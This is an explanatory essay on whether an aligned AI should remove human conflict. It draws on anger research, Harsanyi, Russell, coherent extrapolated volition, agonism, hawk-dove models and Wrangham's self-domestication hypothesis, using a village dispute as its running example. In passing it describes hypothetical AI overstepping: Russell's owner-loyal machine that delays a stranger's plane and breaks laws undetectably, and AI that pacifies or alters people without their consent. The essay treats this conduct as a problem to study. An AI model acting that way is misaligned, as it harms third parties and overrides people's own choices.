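# Should Aligned AI Treat Human Conflict as a Defect to Be Removed?

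## What does it mean to call conflict a defect?

Conflict behaviour is anything people do to gain at a rival's expense or to impose a loss on someone. It ranges from underselling a competitor to killing an enemy. The subject matters to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people would want, because much of what people want would leave others worse off. An AI that serves human interests might treat conflict as a fault and try to remove it. Some biologists, economists and political theorists reply that anger, punishment, rivalry and even some law-breaking serve useful purposes. Much of the disagreement arises because "conflict" covers acts of very different gravity and "defect" has at least three meanings.

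### From competition to war

Suppose Ruth spends three days bringing in her neighbour Tom's harvest, on the understanding that he will then help with hers. When her turn comes, he stays at home, and part of her crop rots. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of how people reason about agreements, takes its definition of a cheat from the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. Tom fits that definition because he accepted a benefit without meeting the requirement that came with it. Ruth is angry, and her response could fall almost anywhere on the scale.

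The mildest possibility is competition. She outbids Tom for a field they both want, and he loses by it, though hurting him need not be her aim. She might rebuke him, which costs him some comfort and perhaps some reputation. Punishment goes further and imposes a cost in answer to a wrong: she refuses to work for him next year. This is second-party punishment, since Ruth is the person he wronged. If a villager who lost nothing also refuses to work with Tom, that is third-party punishment. (There is also antisocial punishment, aimed at people who cooperated.)

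Revenge can look just like punishment from outside, but the motive differs. According to *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a vengeful agent values harm to the wrongdoer for its own sake, while another agent may punish only for the effects of the punishment. Crime is anything that breaks the law, whether stealing a chicken or burning down a barn. In a feud, two families or groups take turns taking revenge, and may attack a wrongdoer's brother for what the wrongdoer did. War is organised armed fighting between whole communities.

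The order is rough (a price war can ruin more people than a petty theft), and most quarrels stop at its milder end. Sell, Sznycer and colleagues (2017) point out in *The grammar of anger* that anger usually leads to no aggression. When it does, the angry person typically starts with signals such as a raised voice, calms down if the opponent gives way, and turns to more dangerous acts only if the opponent hits back or refuses to make peace.

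The useful forms of conflict may not all be mild. In *Groups in Mind*, Tooby and Cosmides (2010) argue that aggression brings bargaining power: it makes rivals give up contested resources, discourages people from doing things that harm the aggressor, and deters attack. They find the same features in wars among foragers. On this view, a threat between neighbours and a raid between bands can benefit the aggressor in the same way, though the raid does far more harm to everyone else.

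### Broken, out of place, or unwanted

In its strictest sense, a defect is a broken mechanism. The best-known version of this idea is Jerome Wakefield's 1992 proposal that a mental disorder is a "harmful dysfunction", which requires both harm and dysfunction. *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept* (Lilienfeld and Marino, 1995), which argues against the proposal, summarizes harm as a value judgement that the condition is undesirable, and dysfunction as the failure of a system to work as natural selection designed it.

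Anger can plausibly malfunction in this way. Psychiatrists diagnose intermittent explosive disorder in people whose outbursts are grossly out of proportion to the provocation. Estimates of its prevalence range from 4 to 6 percent, depending on the criteria used. *Comprehensive Review and Meta‐Analysis of Psychological and Pharmacological Treatment* (Liu, Yin and Jiang, 2025) reproduces the research criteria, which require about two outbursts a week over three months, or three in a year that damage property or injure a person or animal. Ruth's single outburst of shouting over a rotten crop falls far short of these criteria.

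The line may not be firm, though. The surveys behind *Intermittent explosive disorder subtypes in the general population* counted anger as disproportionate if respondents said, for instance, that they "got a lot more angry than most people would have been". This measures how unusual a person's anger is, which is at best indirect evidence that a mechanism has failed. Lilienfeld and Marino raise a more fundamental objection. They maintain that many mental functions are by-products of adaptations, and that natural selection never favoured them for anything. If feuding, say, were a by-product of loyalty and anger, it would have no design to fall short of, so it could not count as broken under Wakefield's test. Either way, this sense of "defect" supports treating a small minority but gives no argument against ordinary anger.

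A trait can also be intact but in the wrong environment. Biologists call this evolutionary mismatch. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defines it as a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effects for which it was selected, or makes it worse at producing them. Cofnas rightly drops an earlier definition's requirement that the result be harmful. Mice may have mechanisms for escaping cats, and those mechanisms do nothing where there are no cats, but the absence of cats is good for mice.

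Discomfort doesn't prove mismatch either. In *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026) stress that anxiety under threat, or strain during a contest, may be an adaptation working normally. But they also propose that large populations, fragmented communities, inequality and constant displays of status make modern people feel more competition than their ancestors did, and that this leads to hostility. This hypothesis comes from a conceptual review and has not yet been tested as a whole.

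Ruth's anger might count as a defect if she took it online. In the village, her complaint reaches a few dozen people who know both parties. On a social network it may reach thousands of strangers, each adding a mild rebuke, and together they could wreck Tom's life over three days' work. *Morality in the anthropocene* (Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel, 2024) argues that outrage and punishment served small groups well but misfire online because of this scale and distance. It also reports an objection by Bor and Petersen that people are about as hostile offline as online, so the internet mainly makes hostile people easier to see. The paper replies that the extra visibility is itself the change, since it gives onlookers a false picture of how angry everybody is. That reply seems fair, but it places much of the trouble in the network, so a remedy could start there and leave Ruth's temper alone.

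In the last sense, a defect is a trait that the people who have it do not want. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay on free will, which course notes from Pomona College quote at length, gives the classic example of an addict who craves a drug but wishes the craving did not move him to act. Ruth may feel that way about her anger, or she may equally think it is just what the occasion calls for.

People sometimes want unpleasant emotions. Maya Tamir and colleagues, in *The secret to happiness* (2017), asked 2,324 people in eight countries which emotions they felt and which they wished to feel. The magazine *Spirituality & Health* (2017) reports that the participants were university students and that 10 percent of them wanted to feel more of emotions such as anger and hatred. The answer can also depend on how the question is asked. Tamir and Ford, in *Should people pursue feelings that feel good or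 feelings that do good?*, found greater well-being among people who in general wanted more happiness and less anger. But when they asked about particular situations, people who wanted to feel anger in confrontations, where it might be useful, also had greater well-being. If an AI asked Ruth whether she would like to be a less angry person, she might say yes, but the AI wouldn't learn whether she wants to be calm when she knocks on Tom's door. Tom would certainly like her to be calm, but he is the target of her anger, and his dislike of it does not make it a defect in this sense.

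### Evolved function, social function and value

The evolved function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Sell and colleagues hold that anger evolved to bargain for better treatment, and their theory is precise enough to work through. Each person, they suppose, carries a "welfare tradeoff ratio" toward each other person, which sets how much weight the other's welfare gets:

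ratio of X toward Y = the smallest (benefit to X ÷ cost to Y) at which X will impose the cost

With a ratio of 1/2, Tom would make Ruth lose 2 to gain 1 himself, but would not make her lose 9 to gain 4. If he gained 1 by staying at home and she lost 3, his ratio toward her can be no higher than 1/3. If Ruth feels entitled to 1/2, the gap makes her angry, and in her anger she pushes him to raise the ratio by threatening to harm him or to stop helping him. This would explain why a sincere apology often ends the matter even when Tom does nothing to make up for her loss, because the apology is evidence that he will weigh her interests differently next time.

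The theory predicts more anger when the harm is large, when the offender gained little, and when he knew whom he was hurting. Sell and colleagues tested these predictions, and three related ones about arguments, in 23 experiments with participants from the United States, Australia, Turkey, Romania and India, and from the Shuar, a people of the Ecuadorian Amazon. The results held in all six cultures. Participants judged imagined incidents, so the experiments are good evidence about what triggers anger but only indirect evidence about what anger did for our ancestors.

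Bargaining for better treatment is different from seeking justice. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where the theory was developed, predicts that people with more bargaining power, such as physically stronger men, will feel entitled to more and anger more easily. If Ruth were the strongest person in the valley, her anger could fully serve its evolved function by getting her more than her fair share.

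A behaviour's social function is what it now contributes to a group, whatever its origin. When the other villagers see Tom make amends, they may keep their own bargains more carefully. *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining* cites experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split and leave both with nothing. In one version, players made fairer offers to angry opponents than to happy ones. Anger may work there as a costly signal, an act that is believable evidence of a trait because people who lack the trait would lose more by it. But a concession to one angry person does not necessarily benefit the group. If Ruth and Tom settle in private, or she frightens him into paying double, she gains and the village may gain nothing.

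Whether Ruth's anger is good is a third question, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about it. *Self-Construals, Anger Regulation, and Life Satisfaction in the United States and Japan* describes American norms that tolerate or even encourage venting frustration, and Japanese norms that condemn it for the sake of social harmony. Knowing what anger evolved to do doesn't settle which norms are better. Cofnas makes this point about depression, arguing that even if it is an adaptation that helps people give up hopeless goals, an environment that never triggered it would be a good one, other things equal. Similarly, if nobody in the village cheated, Ruth would have no cheating to be angry about, and she would hardly miss it. Ending the cheating is different from removing her capacity for anger while Tom continues to cheat.

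### What an AI could do about it

Here, an aligned AI is one whose actions serve the interests of the people it affects. The difficulty starts because Ruth and Tom are both among those people. One simple way to build such an AI would be to give it a harmony objective, which rewards it for reducing the conflict it can observe. The Center on Long-Term Risk has studied whether an AI should itself be capable of spite, which is a separate question from what it should do about human hostility.

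An AI could act on conflict in four ways:

- It could give hostile preferences no weight. Ruth wants help with her crop and wants Tom to suffer; the AI helps with the crop and ignores the other wish.
- It could step into the dispute, by mediating, by talking Ruth out of an angry letter, or by refusing to send it.
- It could change incentives and institutions. Had Tom put down a deposit before Ruth began work, he would probably have turned up.
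- It could change people, so that Ruth no longer reacts to being cheated as she does now.

Changing people is already possible to a degree. Liu and colleagues pooled 12 randomised trials for intermittent explosive disorder and found that psychological treatment, especially cognitive behavioural therapy, reduced aggression more than drugs did, while the antidepressant fluoxetine helped with irritability. Philosophers also discuss similar changes to people without a diagnosis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* entry includes "moral enhancement", genetic or neurological intervention meant to help people live together more peacefully. Healthy people may not want this. In four studies, Riis and Simmons, in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, found young people much more reluctant to take drugs that alter traits they regard as fundamental to who they are than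 drugs that improve traits such as concentration. People who see a quick temper as part of their character would presumably be reluctant to take a drug that changed it.

An AI could have any of four broad aims. It could remove as much conflict as it can. It could preserve conflict, an aim supported by agonism, the political theory that conflict between adversaries is permanent and that institutions should contain it without hoping to overcome it. It could redirect conflict into less harmful practices that serve the same purpose, as a small-claims court might for Ruth. Or it could leave the choice to the people concerned. Someone can favour different aims for different behaviours, such as removing feuds but preserving competition. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, could lead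 to any of the four, depending on what people would want.

The case for preserving or redirecting conflict depends on factual claims, any of which could be false. Evolutionary writers say that aggression spread because it benefited the aggressor, which leaves open whether it benefited anyone else. Others hold that punishment keeps people cooperating, both in laboratory games and in small societies without police, and that anger and revenge show people what sort of person they are dealing with. Economists have argued that rivalry drives innovation, and that past some point preventing another crime costs more than the crime does. It is also possible that real groups have reduced aggression without losing anything they needed, which would count against all of these claims.

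## Why might an aligned AI remove conflict, and who objects?

Suppose Ruth owns an AI that serves only her. While she is furious with Tom, it will look for ways to hurt him. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, discusses such "loyal" machines in *Human Compatible* (2019). In his first example, the machine delays somebody's plane so that its owner can keep a dinner date. He argues that laws would not contain such machines, because a capable one with an unscrupulous owner would break them in ways nobody could detect. An owner who enjoys other people's suffering would be worse still. So the AI has to consider Tom's interests too. But then it must combine them with Ruth's somehow, and someone has to decide whether her wish to see Tom suffer should count.

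### Leaving hostile wishes out of the sum

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi defended preference utilitarianism, which tells us to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible and makes each person the judge of what is good for them. But he first replaced what people seem to want with what they would want if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. That alone would end some quarrels, such as one in which Ruth is angry with Tom for staying at home because she doesn't know he had broken his leg.

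Harsanyi's next step applies even to wishes that survive this correction. He excluded antisocial preferences altogether, and listed "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" as examples. Utilitarian duties, he argued, come from goodwill toward people in general, and goodwill toward Ruth cannot oblige anyone to help her hurt Tom. Her wish for help with the harvest still counts in full. (Not every utilitarian agrees. J. J. C. Smart, whom Harsanyi cites for the contrary view, thought pleasure good in itself even when a sadist feels it, and bad only for what it leads to.)

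Russell puts the idea into equations. Let w be a person's own well-being, meaning such things as food, safety and comfort, and let c be a "caring factor" that measures how much one person cares about another's well-being:

Ruth's utility = w(Ruth) + c(Ruth→Tom) × w(Tom)

Tom's utility = w(Tom) + c(Tom→Ruth) × w(Ruth)

If Ruth's factor is positive, she is happier when Tom does well. At zero she is merely selfish. If it is negative, she is happier when he does badly, even if she gets nothing else out of it, and Russell calls this "negative altruism". An AI that maximises the total of the two utilities is maximising

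[1 + c(Tom→Ruth)] × w(Ruth) + [1 + c(Ruth→Tom)] × w(Tom)

so the weight it gives to Tom's well-being depends on how Ruth feels about him. Say Tom is indifferent to her, and her factor toward him has fallen to −0.5. The AI has time to mend one roof. Mending hers is worth 3 to her and mending his is worth 5 to him. Tom's well-being has a weight of only 0.5, so his roof scores 2.5 and Ruth gets the repair. If the AI sets her negative factor to zero, his roof scores 5 and he gets it.

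Tom's position gets worse as he gains enemies. If twenty villagers each dislike him only mildly, with a factor of −0.1, his weight is 1 − 2 = −1, and the AI would count making him worse off as an improvement. Unpopular minorities are often in Tom's position, and protecting them is probably the best reason for having the filter.

Russell writes of giving hostile feelings like Ruth's little or no weight, but neither he nor Harsanyi proposes to stop her having them. Yet when Ruth shouts at Tom, an AI with the filter counts his distress but not her satisfaction in it. Unless the shouting has some later benefit, the AI counts it as a pure loss, and so has a reason to calm her down beforehand if it can. This is a good argument for removing conflict wherever the hostility does nothing useful.

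The filter would leave ordinary competition alone, such as Ruth's bid for the field that Tom also wants. Envy and pride are more awkward, and Russell thinks they are far more common than sadism. He retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The man had lost his house, his animals and a child, and said he was happy because his neighbour had lost a wife and all his children. In Russell's terms envy is unhappiness at having less than someone else, and pride is pleasure at having more. When he adds them to the equation, it becomes

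Ruth's utility = (1 + envy + pride) × w(Ruth) + (c − envy − pride) × w(Tom)

Envy and pride lower the weight Ruth gives Tom's well-being, just as malice would, and an AI watching her behavior may be unable to tell them from a lack of caring. Suppose her caring factor is 0.5 and her envy and pride add up to 0.25. She then weighs Tom's well-being at 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or one fifth of her own, and makes the same choices as a woman with a caring factor of 0.2 and no envy or pride. Russell also worries that people may need some of these feelings for their self-esteem. He gives an Olympic medal as an example of a good that people value partly because others lack it. An AI that gave no weight to wanting to beat other people would ignore much of an athlete's reason for competing.

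### Telling punishment from spite

Ada, another villager, lost nothing when Tom cheated Ruth, but she wants him to lose money for it. Peter has wanted Tom to lose money ever since Tom built a bigger house than his. Both might have a factor of −0.2 toward Tom, and an AI that sets negative factors to zero would ignore both wishes. Yet wishes like Ada's may keep villagers honest, if punishment does keep people cooperating.

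Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*, a short essay on spite in economic games, treats the two wishes as different in kind, because punishing someone who broke a norm is prosocial and acting from envy or malice is not. Experimenters can tell the two apart because they control what the target has done. If a player pays to destroy the money of someone who has done nothing wrong, the player can't be enforcing a norm. In the village, an AI would instead have to work out what each person would want if events had gone differently. If Tom had turned up for the harvest, Peter would still want him to lose money, but Ada would not.

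That test catches Peter, but it doesn't distinguish Ada from someone out for revenge, who would also have been content if Tom had turned up. To tell them apart, the AI would need to know whether Ada would still want Tom to pay if doing so changed nobody's behaviour. Ada may not know this herself, and Peter has good reason to say that he only cares about cheating.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values. A factor of −0.2, for example, records how strongly Ada wants Tom to lose, but not why. Harsanyi seems to have seen this problem. He compared his exclusion to Leonard Nelson's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, regretted that Nelson had given no clear criterion for telling them apart, and left the matter for another occasion. Putting resentment on the list makes the problem worse, because people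 ordinarily feel resentment when someone has wronged them, and Ruth's whole complaint against Tom could count as resentment.

Russell suggests a way around this problem in an endnote. He classes revenge-based punishment as malice, grants that it helps keep community members in line, and says an equally effective policy of deterrence and prevention could replace it. The AI would ignore what Ruth, Ada and Peter want to happen to Tom and consider only what a penalty would achieve. If a fine costs Tom 2 and prevents later cheating that would cost other people 5, he pays it, even if nobody in the village is angry with him. Ada gets what she wants without anyone having to examine her motives.

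Harsanyi's theory would support a stricter version. He thought people should judge general rules by the effects those rules have when everyone knows them. One broken promise does little damage, but a rule that allowed easy exceptions would make every promise less reliable. Similarly, a known rule that cheats are always fined could be worth having even where a single fine does more harm than it prevents.

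This settles the matter only if the replacement is as effective as the revenge it replaces, and Russell's note gives no evidence that it is. Someone also has to run the policy. In the village now, the angry people do the punishing, without pay. If an AI calmed them down before there was a court or a system of deposits, the cheating would continue unpunished.

### What people would want on reflection

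*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) deals with hostile wishes without listing forbidden ones. Its AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought more, were closer to who they wish they were, and had spent more years growing up together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts other people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that this is a rationalisation and that Fred simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred wants. Harsanyi would exclude the wish because nobody else has a duty to further it, whereas Yudkowsky excludes it because it conflicts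 with Fred's own standards. Fred's hatred is a defect in the sense that he does not want to have it.

This works only if Fred has those standards. A man brought up to believe that he must avenge his brother might reflect for years and still want revenge. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) cites David Hume's point that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harming others, and concludes that an AI might need further limits on what it may do.

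In Yudkowsky's scheme some of the protection comes from other people. Steve and his friends would object to the killing, and strong objections reduce the agreement that the AI needs before it acts. The rule is not a majority vote: a mild, confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity can lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, it should fail "visibly and safely" and not guess. (Yudkowsky was already revising some of these rules within the same document.)

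Both supporters and critics often take the proposal to imply that many disagreements would disappear on reflection. If so, an AI could remove a lot of conflict just by acting on the agreement people would have reached. Ruth and Tom, for example, may disagree about whether Tom's bad back excused him, but they might well agree if both knew how bad it was. But nobody has carried out anything like the full extrapolation, so we can only guess how much agreement it would produce.

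Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that there is a single moral theory for everyone to discover, and wants the AI to leave options open where humanity hasn't yet decided. He suggests that people would be better off with a small set of background rules than with an AI that arranged every detail of their daily lives. He also wants to avoid a future like that of *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from pain and distress without regard for their liberty.

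### Why keep any of it?

The idea that conflict does people good is much older than AI. In a 1784 essay on universal history, Immanuel Kant described what he called "unsocial sociability": people need one another's company but cannot bear to give way to one another. He thought ambition and greed push them out of their natural laziness, and that without these they would live like contented shepherds and never develop their talents. He compared people to trees in a forest, which grow straight because each has to compete for light. But he valued discord as a means, and he thought the same pressure eventually drives people to live under law and states to form a federation. His argument therefore gives little support to prolonging feuds once courts can settle them.

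Others have argued that conflict holds groups together. In 1908 the German sociologist Georg Simmel treated it as a form of social life, since people who fight are at least dealing with each other. He thought people can bear some relationships only because they are able to object, and would otherwise leave them. If Ruth can't shout at her neighbour Tom, she may stop having anything to do with him.

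The American sociologist Lewis Coser built on Simmel in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956). He distinguished "realistic" conflict, in which people want a particular result, from "nonrealistic" conflict, in which they need to release tension and almost any target will do. If Ruth wants compensation, her conflict is realistic, and she will drop it once she has a better way of getting paid. This distinction may be more useful to an AI than Harsanyi's list of bad motives, because working out what would end a quarrel can suggest substitutes for it.

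Coser also warned that a substitute for conflict that only lets people vent may leave the original grievance unchanged. He argued that a society that tolerates many small quarrels, with different people on each side every time, is less likely to split into two hostile camps than one that suppresses them. His book is a work of theory illustrated with cases, so these claims are more hypotheses than findings.

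The political theorist Chantal Mouffe's version of agonism concerns disagreements that no compensation could end. In a 1999 essay she argued that every consensus leaves somebody out, and that politics should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to hold them. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what those require. Mouffe would therefore get rid of the violence and keep the disagreement. If parties pretend to agree, she warned, people will take their passions into identities and moral causes on which compromise is harder.

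In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind writing in their own name, apply similar ideas to AI. They reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up agreeing, which they find in coherent extrapolated volition. They argue that AI designers can drop this assumption and still have a theory of safety, just as mathematicians can drop Euclid's postulate about parallel lines and still have a consistent geometry. They drop convergence because, empirically, some disagreements persist however much education people have and however long they talk.

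On their account, a divided society holds together through courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise. People obey a ruling they dislike because they accept the court's authority, or fear the police, or do well out of the system, or are simply used to it. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to fit in with these arrangements, and they propose four design principles:

- The AI should know enough about its setting to tell which norms apply.
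- Each community should be able to adapt the systems it uses to its own norms.
- The systems should go on learning from approval and disapproval.
- Many overlapping authorities should share control over them, from users to regulators.

They call this the appropriateness framework and describe its task as conflict management. They want to settle conflicts quickly and without violence, but would leave the underlying disagreement in place. If Ruth were about to burn down Tom's barn, they and Harsanyi would presumably want to stop her.

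The framework has more trouble with a village where feuding is the done thing. An AI adapted to local norms ought to help with the feud, unless wider society forbids it. Leibo and colleagues do say that communities must respect broader constraints, but then someone outside the village has to enforce those constraints on people who reject them. The paper also extends its doubts about convergence to questions of fact, which seems too strong. Whether Tom promised to help with the harvest is something a witness could settle, and plenty of quarrels are like that. (Elsewhere the paper does allow that better information can resolve some disagreements.)

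Leibo and colleagues also argue that people struggle to tell important norms from "silly" ones because communities punish violations of both. So even an AI that understood Ada's motives perfectly might not know whether the norm she was enforcing was worth enforcing.

Some alignment researchers who describe their own politics as conservative go further and defend the tension itself. They worry that an AI built to accommodate everyone would create a world where nobody had to compromise because everything adapted to the individual. Status would become mere decoration, and people would no longer grow by persisting against resistance. They compare this to raising children, where a teenager with a ten o'clock curfew is upset but also learns that somebody cares enough to set a limit. They fear that an AI that started by removing the pain people cause each other would go on to remove such limits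 too. They want AI to channel conflict instead, by helping communities maintain their norms and work through their disputes.

The comparison with parents has limits, because parents who set a curfew usually love the child and give up their authority in time. Ruth has no such relationship with Tom, and he would not take her burning down his barn as a sign that he belonged.

### Settling disputes without the people in them

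Critics reply that the conservative researchers misread coherent extrapolated volition. Under the proposal, an AI would act where people would agree, and if people would on reflection prefer to settle their own quarrels, the AI should let them. Yudkowsky includes naughtiness and juvenile mischief among the things he values in humanity. The conservative researchers accept that the procedure could turn out this way, but they answer that people who put their hopes in it expect disagreement to disappear. They also doubt that an extrapolated Ruth would be close enough to the real one to speak for her.

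Another reply to agonism is that if conflict is central to human life, and any efficient way of resolving it destroys something valuable, then so do mediation, markets and elections. Markets and elections settle by price or by vote what people might otherwise fight over. The conservative researchers answered that they don't think conflict is good as such, but they object to solutions that bypass the people in dispute.

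This claim is much narrower and easier to defend. Under it, an AI could get Ruth and Tom to sit down and talk, but it could not predict what they would agree on and move the money overnight, even if the sum were the same. Russell makes a similar point about a woman who wants to climb Everest. A well-designed robot would not carry her to the top, because she wants to get there by her own efforts.

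Harsanyi's theory can allow for this too. He argued that people value free choice in itself, so an option with a worse outcome is still permissible if the value of choosing freely makes up the difference. He had in mind someone who reads a novel when they could be helping the poor, but the same reasoning applies here. Suppose the AI's settlement is worth 10, the one Ruth and Tom would reach is worth 8, and settling it themselves is worth another 3. Their way totals 11, so the AI can leave them to it. If they are likely to come to blows, and the outcome of their own attempt is therefore worth only 2, the total drops to 5 and the AI has a reason to step in.

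Other critics think that AI will change the conditions under which people have tolerated disagreement. Some expect it to create abundance, which would leave people with less to fight over and less need for strict norms. The conservative researchers reply that people would find new things to be short of. Olympic medals support their view, since no increase in production can let everyone come first. This example suggests that rivalry over status would survive abundance, though it gives no reason to think that barn-burning would.

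The argument from power is harder to answer. Tom puts up with Ruth partly because he needs her labour and the village's goodwill, and because he could not defy everyone else. Someone with a powerful enough AI might not need neighbours or fear the courts. Deep disagreement would then be more dangerous than it is now, which is a reason to want more agreement. Mouffe's model of politics between adversaries and the courts that Leibo and colleagues rely on can contain a conflict only while neither side can win outright.

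Leibo and colleagues would try to stop any person, company or AI from gaining that much power. The conservative researchers say they have no complete plan, but they would bind AI systems to publicly known duties and limits, and avoid irreversible steps. If those efforts failed and Ruth's AI became the strongest force in the valley, Tom's safety would depend on whether it gave his well-being any weight when she was angry with him. Harsanyi's filter would then matter more than it does today.

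## Did human aggression evolve because it was useful, and to whom?

One argument for keeping some conflict is that aggression must have been useful because it evolved. It probably was useful to somebody, but a trait can spread while leaving the whole population worse off, because natural selection favours traits that help the individuals who have them leave more descendants than their rivals. Biologists have a simple model of how this happens.

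### Hawks and doves

The hawk-dove game grew out of work by John Maynard Smith and George Price in the 1970s. Two animals compete for a prize, such as a carcass, worth V = 40, measured by its effect on how many offspring they leave. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury subtracts C = 100 on the same scale. A dove makes threats but retreats if the other animal attacks. When two animals of the same type meet, each is equally likely to get the prize, but two doves settle the contest without injury.

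| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | (V − C)/2 = −30 | V = 40 |
| A dove earns | 0 | V/2 = 20 |

If every animal were a dove, each would average 20. But a single hawk among them would earn 40 from every meeting, so it would leave more offspring and hawks would become more common. They would then start running into each other. If p is the share of hawks in the population,

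hawk's average = −30p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 70p

dove's average = 20(1 − p) = 20 − 20p

Hawks and doves do equally well when p = 0.4, which is V/C. When hawks are rarer than that, they do better than doves and increase, and when they are more common, they do worse and decline. At 0.4 both kinds average 12. No animal can gain by behaving differently, so the mixture is stable, although all of them would be better off in a population of doves, where the average is 20. The difference of 8 is due entirely to injuries, since fighting produces no extra carcasses. Two hawks meet in 16 percent of contests and one of them loses 100, which works out at 16 per contest, or 8 per animal.

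Aggression can therefore be an evolved, stable and healthy trait and still be wasteful. The model also shows a problem with trying to remove it. If an AI calmed nearly everybody, leaving only 5 percent of the population as hawks, the doves would average 19, up from 12. But the remaining hawks would average 36.5, about three times what they got before. Pacifying most people rewards those who stay aggressive, and the people who refuse the treatment may well be those who expect to gain from refusing.

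A more durable solution is to make bullying expensive. If the rest of the group can make a hawk lose more than 20 per contest on average, even a lone hawk will do worse than the doves around it, and hawks will die out. (The model ignores a lot, including differences in strength and the fact that people remember who hit them.)

### Hot and cold aggression

If Ruth shoves Tom when he laughs at her rotten crop, that is reactive aggression, an impulsive response to a threat or provocation. If she waits a week and burns down his barn while he is at market, that is proactive aggression, which is planned and aims at some goal. *Cold-Blooded and on Purpose*, a review of the biology of proactive aggression, reports that the two overlap in behaviour but have partly separate hormonal, genetic and neural mechanisms. Harvard anthropologist Richard Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that they involve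 the same parts of the brain but different wiring between them. Selection can therefore change one without the other, and he gave the example of rats bred to be high in proactive and low in reactive aggression.

The distinction isn't clean. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* notes that the same person can show both types and that researchers dispute any strict division between them. Revenge is especially hard to classify, since Ruth could plan her arson carefully and still be furious when she lights the match.

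Distinguishing planned from reactive aggression helps with an old argument about whether people are violent by nature. According to *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, humans have a high propensity for planned aggression, as chimpanzees do, and a low propensity for reactive aggression, as bonobos do, so both sides are partly right. Within their own groups, people fight roughly a hundred to a thousand times less often than wild chimpanzees or bonobos do.

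Mild and lethal aggression may also have separate evolutionary histories. *Origins of violence* (Majolo, Wakes and Ruta, 2026) compared 100 kinds of group-living primates, including humans. In species where adults kill members of other groups, adults also tended to kill members of their own, with an evolutionary correlation of about 0.5. The correlation between mild aggression and killing within a group was only 0.09, with large uncertainty. The study recorded only whether observers had ever seen killing in a species, because it lacked data on rates. A comparison between species also can't show whether a particular quarrel will turn violent. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that an AI could reduce murder by reducing everyday arguments.

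### Did executions make people tamer?

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm studied how mobile foragers, who live by hunting and gathering and move camp often, manage without dominant males. He concluded that they have an upside-down hierarchy, in which the majority jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. They begin with ridicule, reprimands and ostracism. If a bully persists, they may kill him. In the hawk-dove game, these punishments are the extra penalty that makes playing hawk a losing strategy. If we count death as a loss of 1,000, a just over 2 percent chance of execution per contest would be enough.

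Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, proposes that such killings changed human nature. Domesticated mammals tend to have shorter faces and smaller teeth than their wild relatives, and when Russian experimenters bred foxes only for tameness, the foxes also developed other features typical of domestic animals. The earliest known fossils of our species, about 315,000 years old, also have shorter faces and smaller teeth than those of earlier humans. Wrangham infers that something had begun to select against reactive aggression, a process he calls self-domestication.

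Wrangham considers nine explanations, and several fail because they don't account for a bully strong enough to take food and mates by force. Such a man would not need women to prefer him or foragers to choose him as a hunting partner. He could only be held back by people able to stop him, and Wrangham thinks language made this possible. Weaker men could find out whether others also wanted the bully dead, and agree on a time and place to kill him. They ran little risk because they could catch him when he was unable to fight back. Over thousands of generations, men who lost their tempers would have left fewer descendants, but the ability to plan a killing would not have been selected against.

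Chimpanzees also gang up on members of their own group, but with the opposite result. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham (2021) reexamined 13 such attacks that Boehm had collected. The top-ranking male was an attacker in six of them and a victim in three. Whoever held the top rank after an attack had always led it. The attacks seem to have been unplanned fights over rank, and they rewarded the bullies.

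If Wrangham is right, planned violence helped to make people tamer. This counts against treating aggression as one quantity that an AI could turn down, though it doesn't make executions good. A drug that made people less irritable would mainly reduce reactive aggression and do little to stop someone who plans his violence. If it also made his neighbours less willing to band together against him, he would be better off.

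The killings did not serve everyone. Men who could safely kill a bully could do the same to anyone else, and Wrangham suggests that rivals, troublemakers and people who seemed to bring bad luck were also at risk. He thinks this is why humans came to care so much about conforming and being thought well of. The arrangement was good for the men in the alliance, but women may have gained less, since men could still coerce them a great deal.

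Wrangham admits that nobody knows how often early humans executed each other, and that nobody has formally modelled when subordinates benefit from killing a leader, who may be useful to them. Fossil injuries provide little further evidence. One comparison of skulls from our species and from Neanderthals, who show no sign of self-domestication, found damage in about 5 percent of each. Hunting accidents may account for some of the damage.

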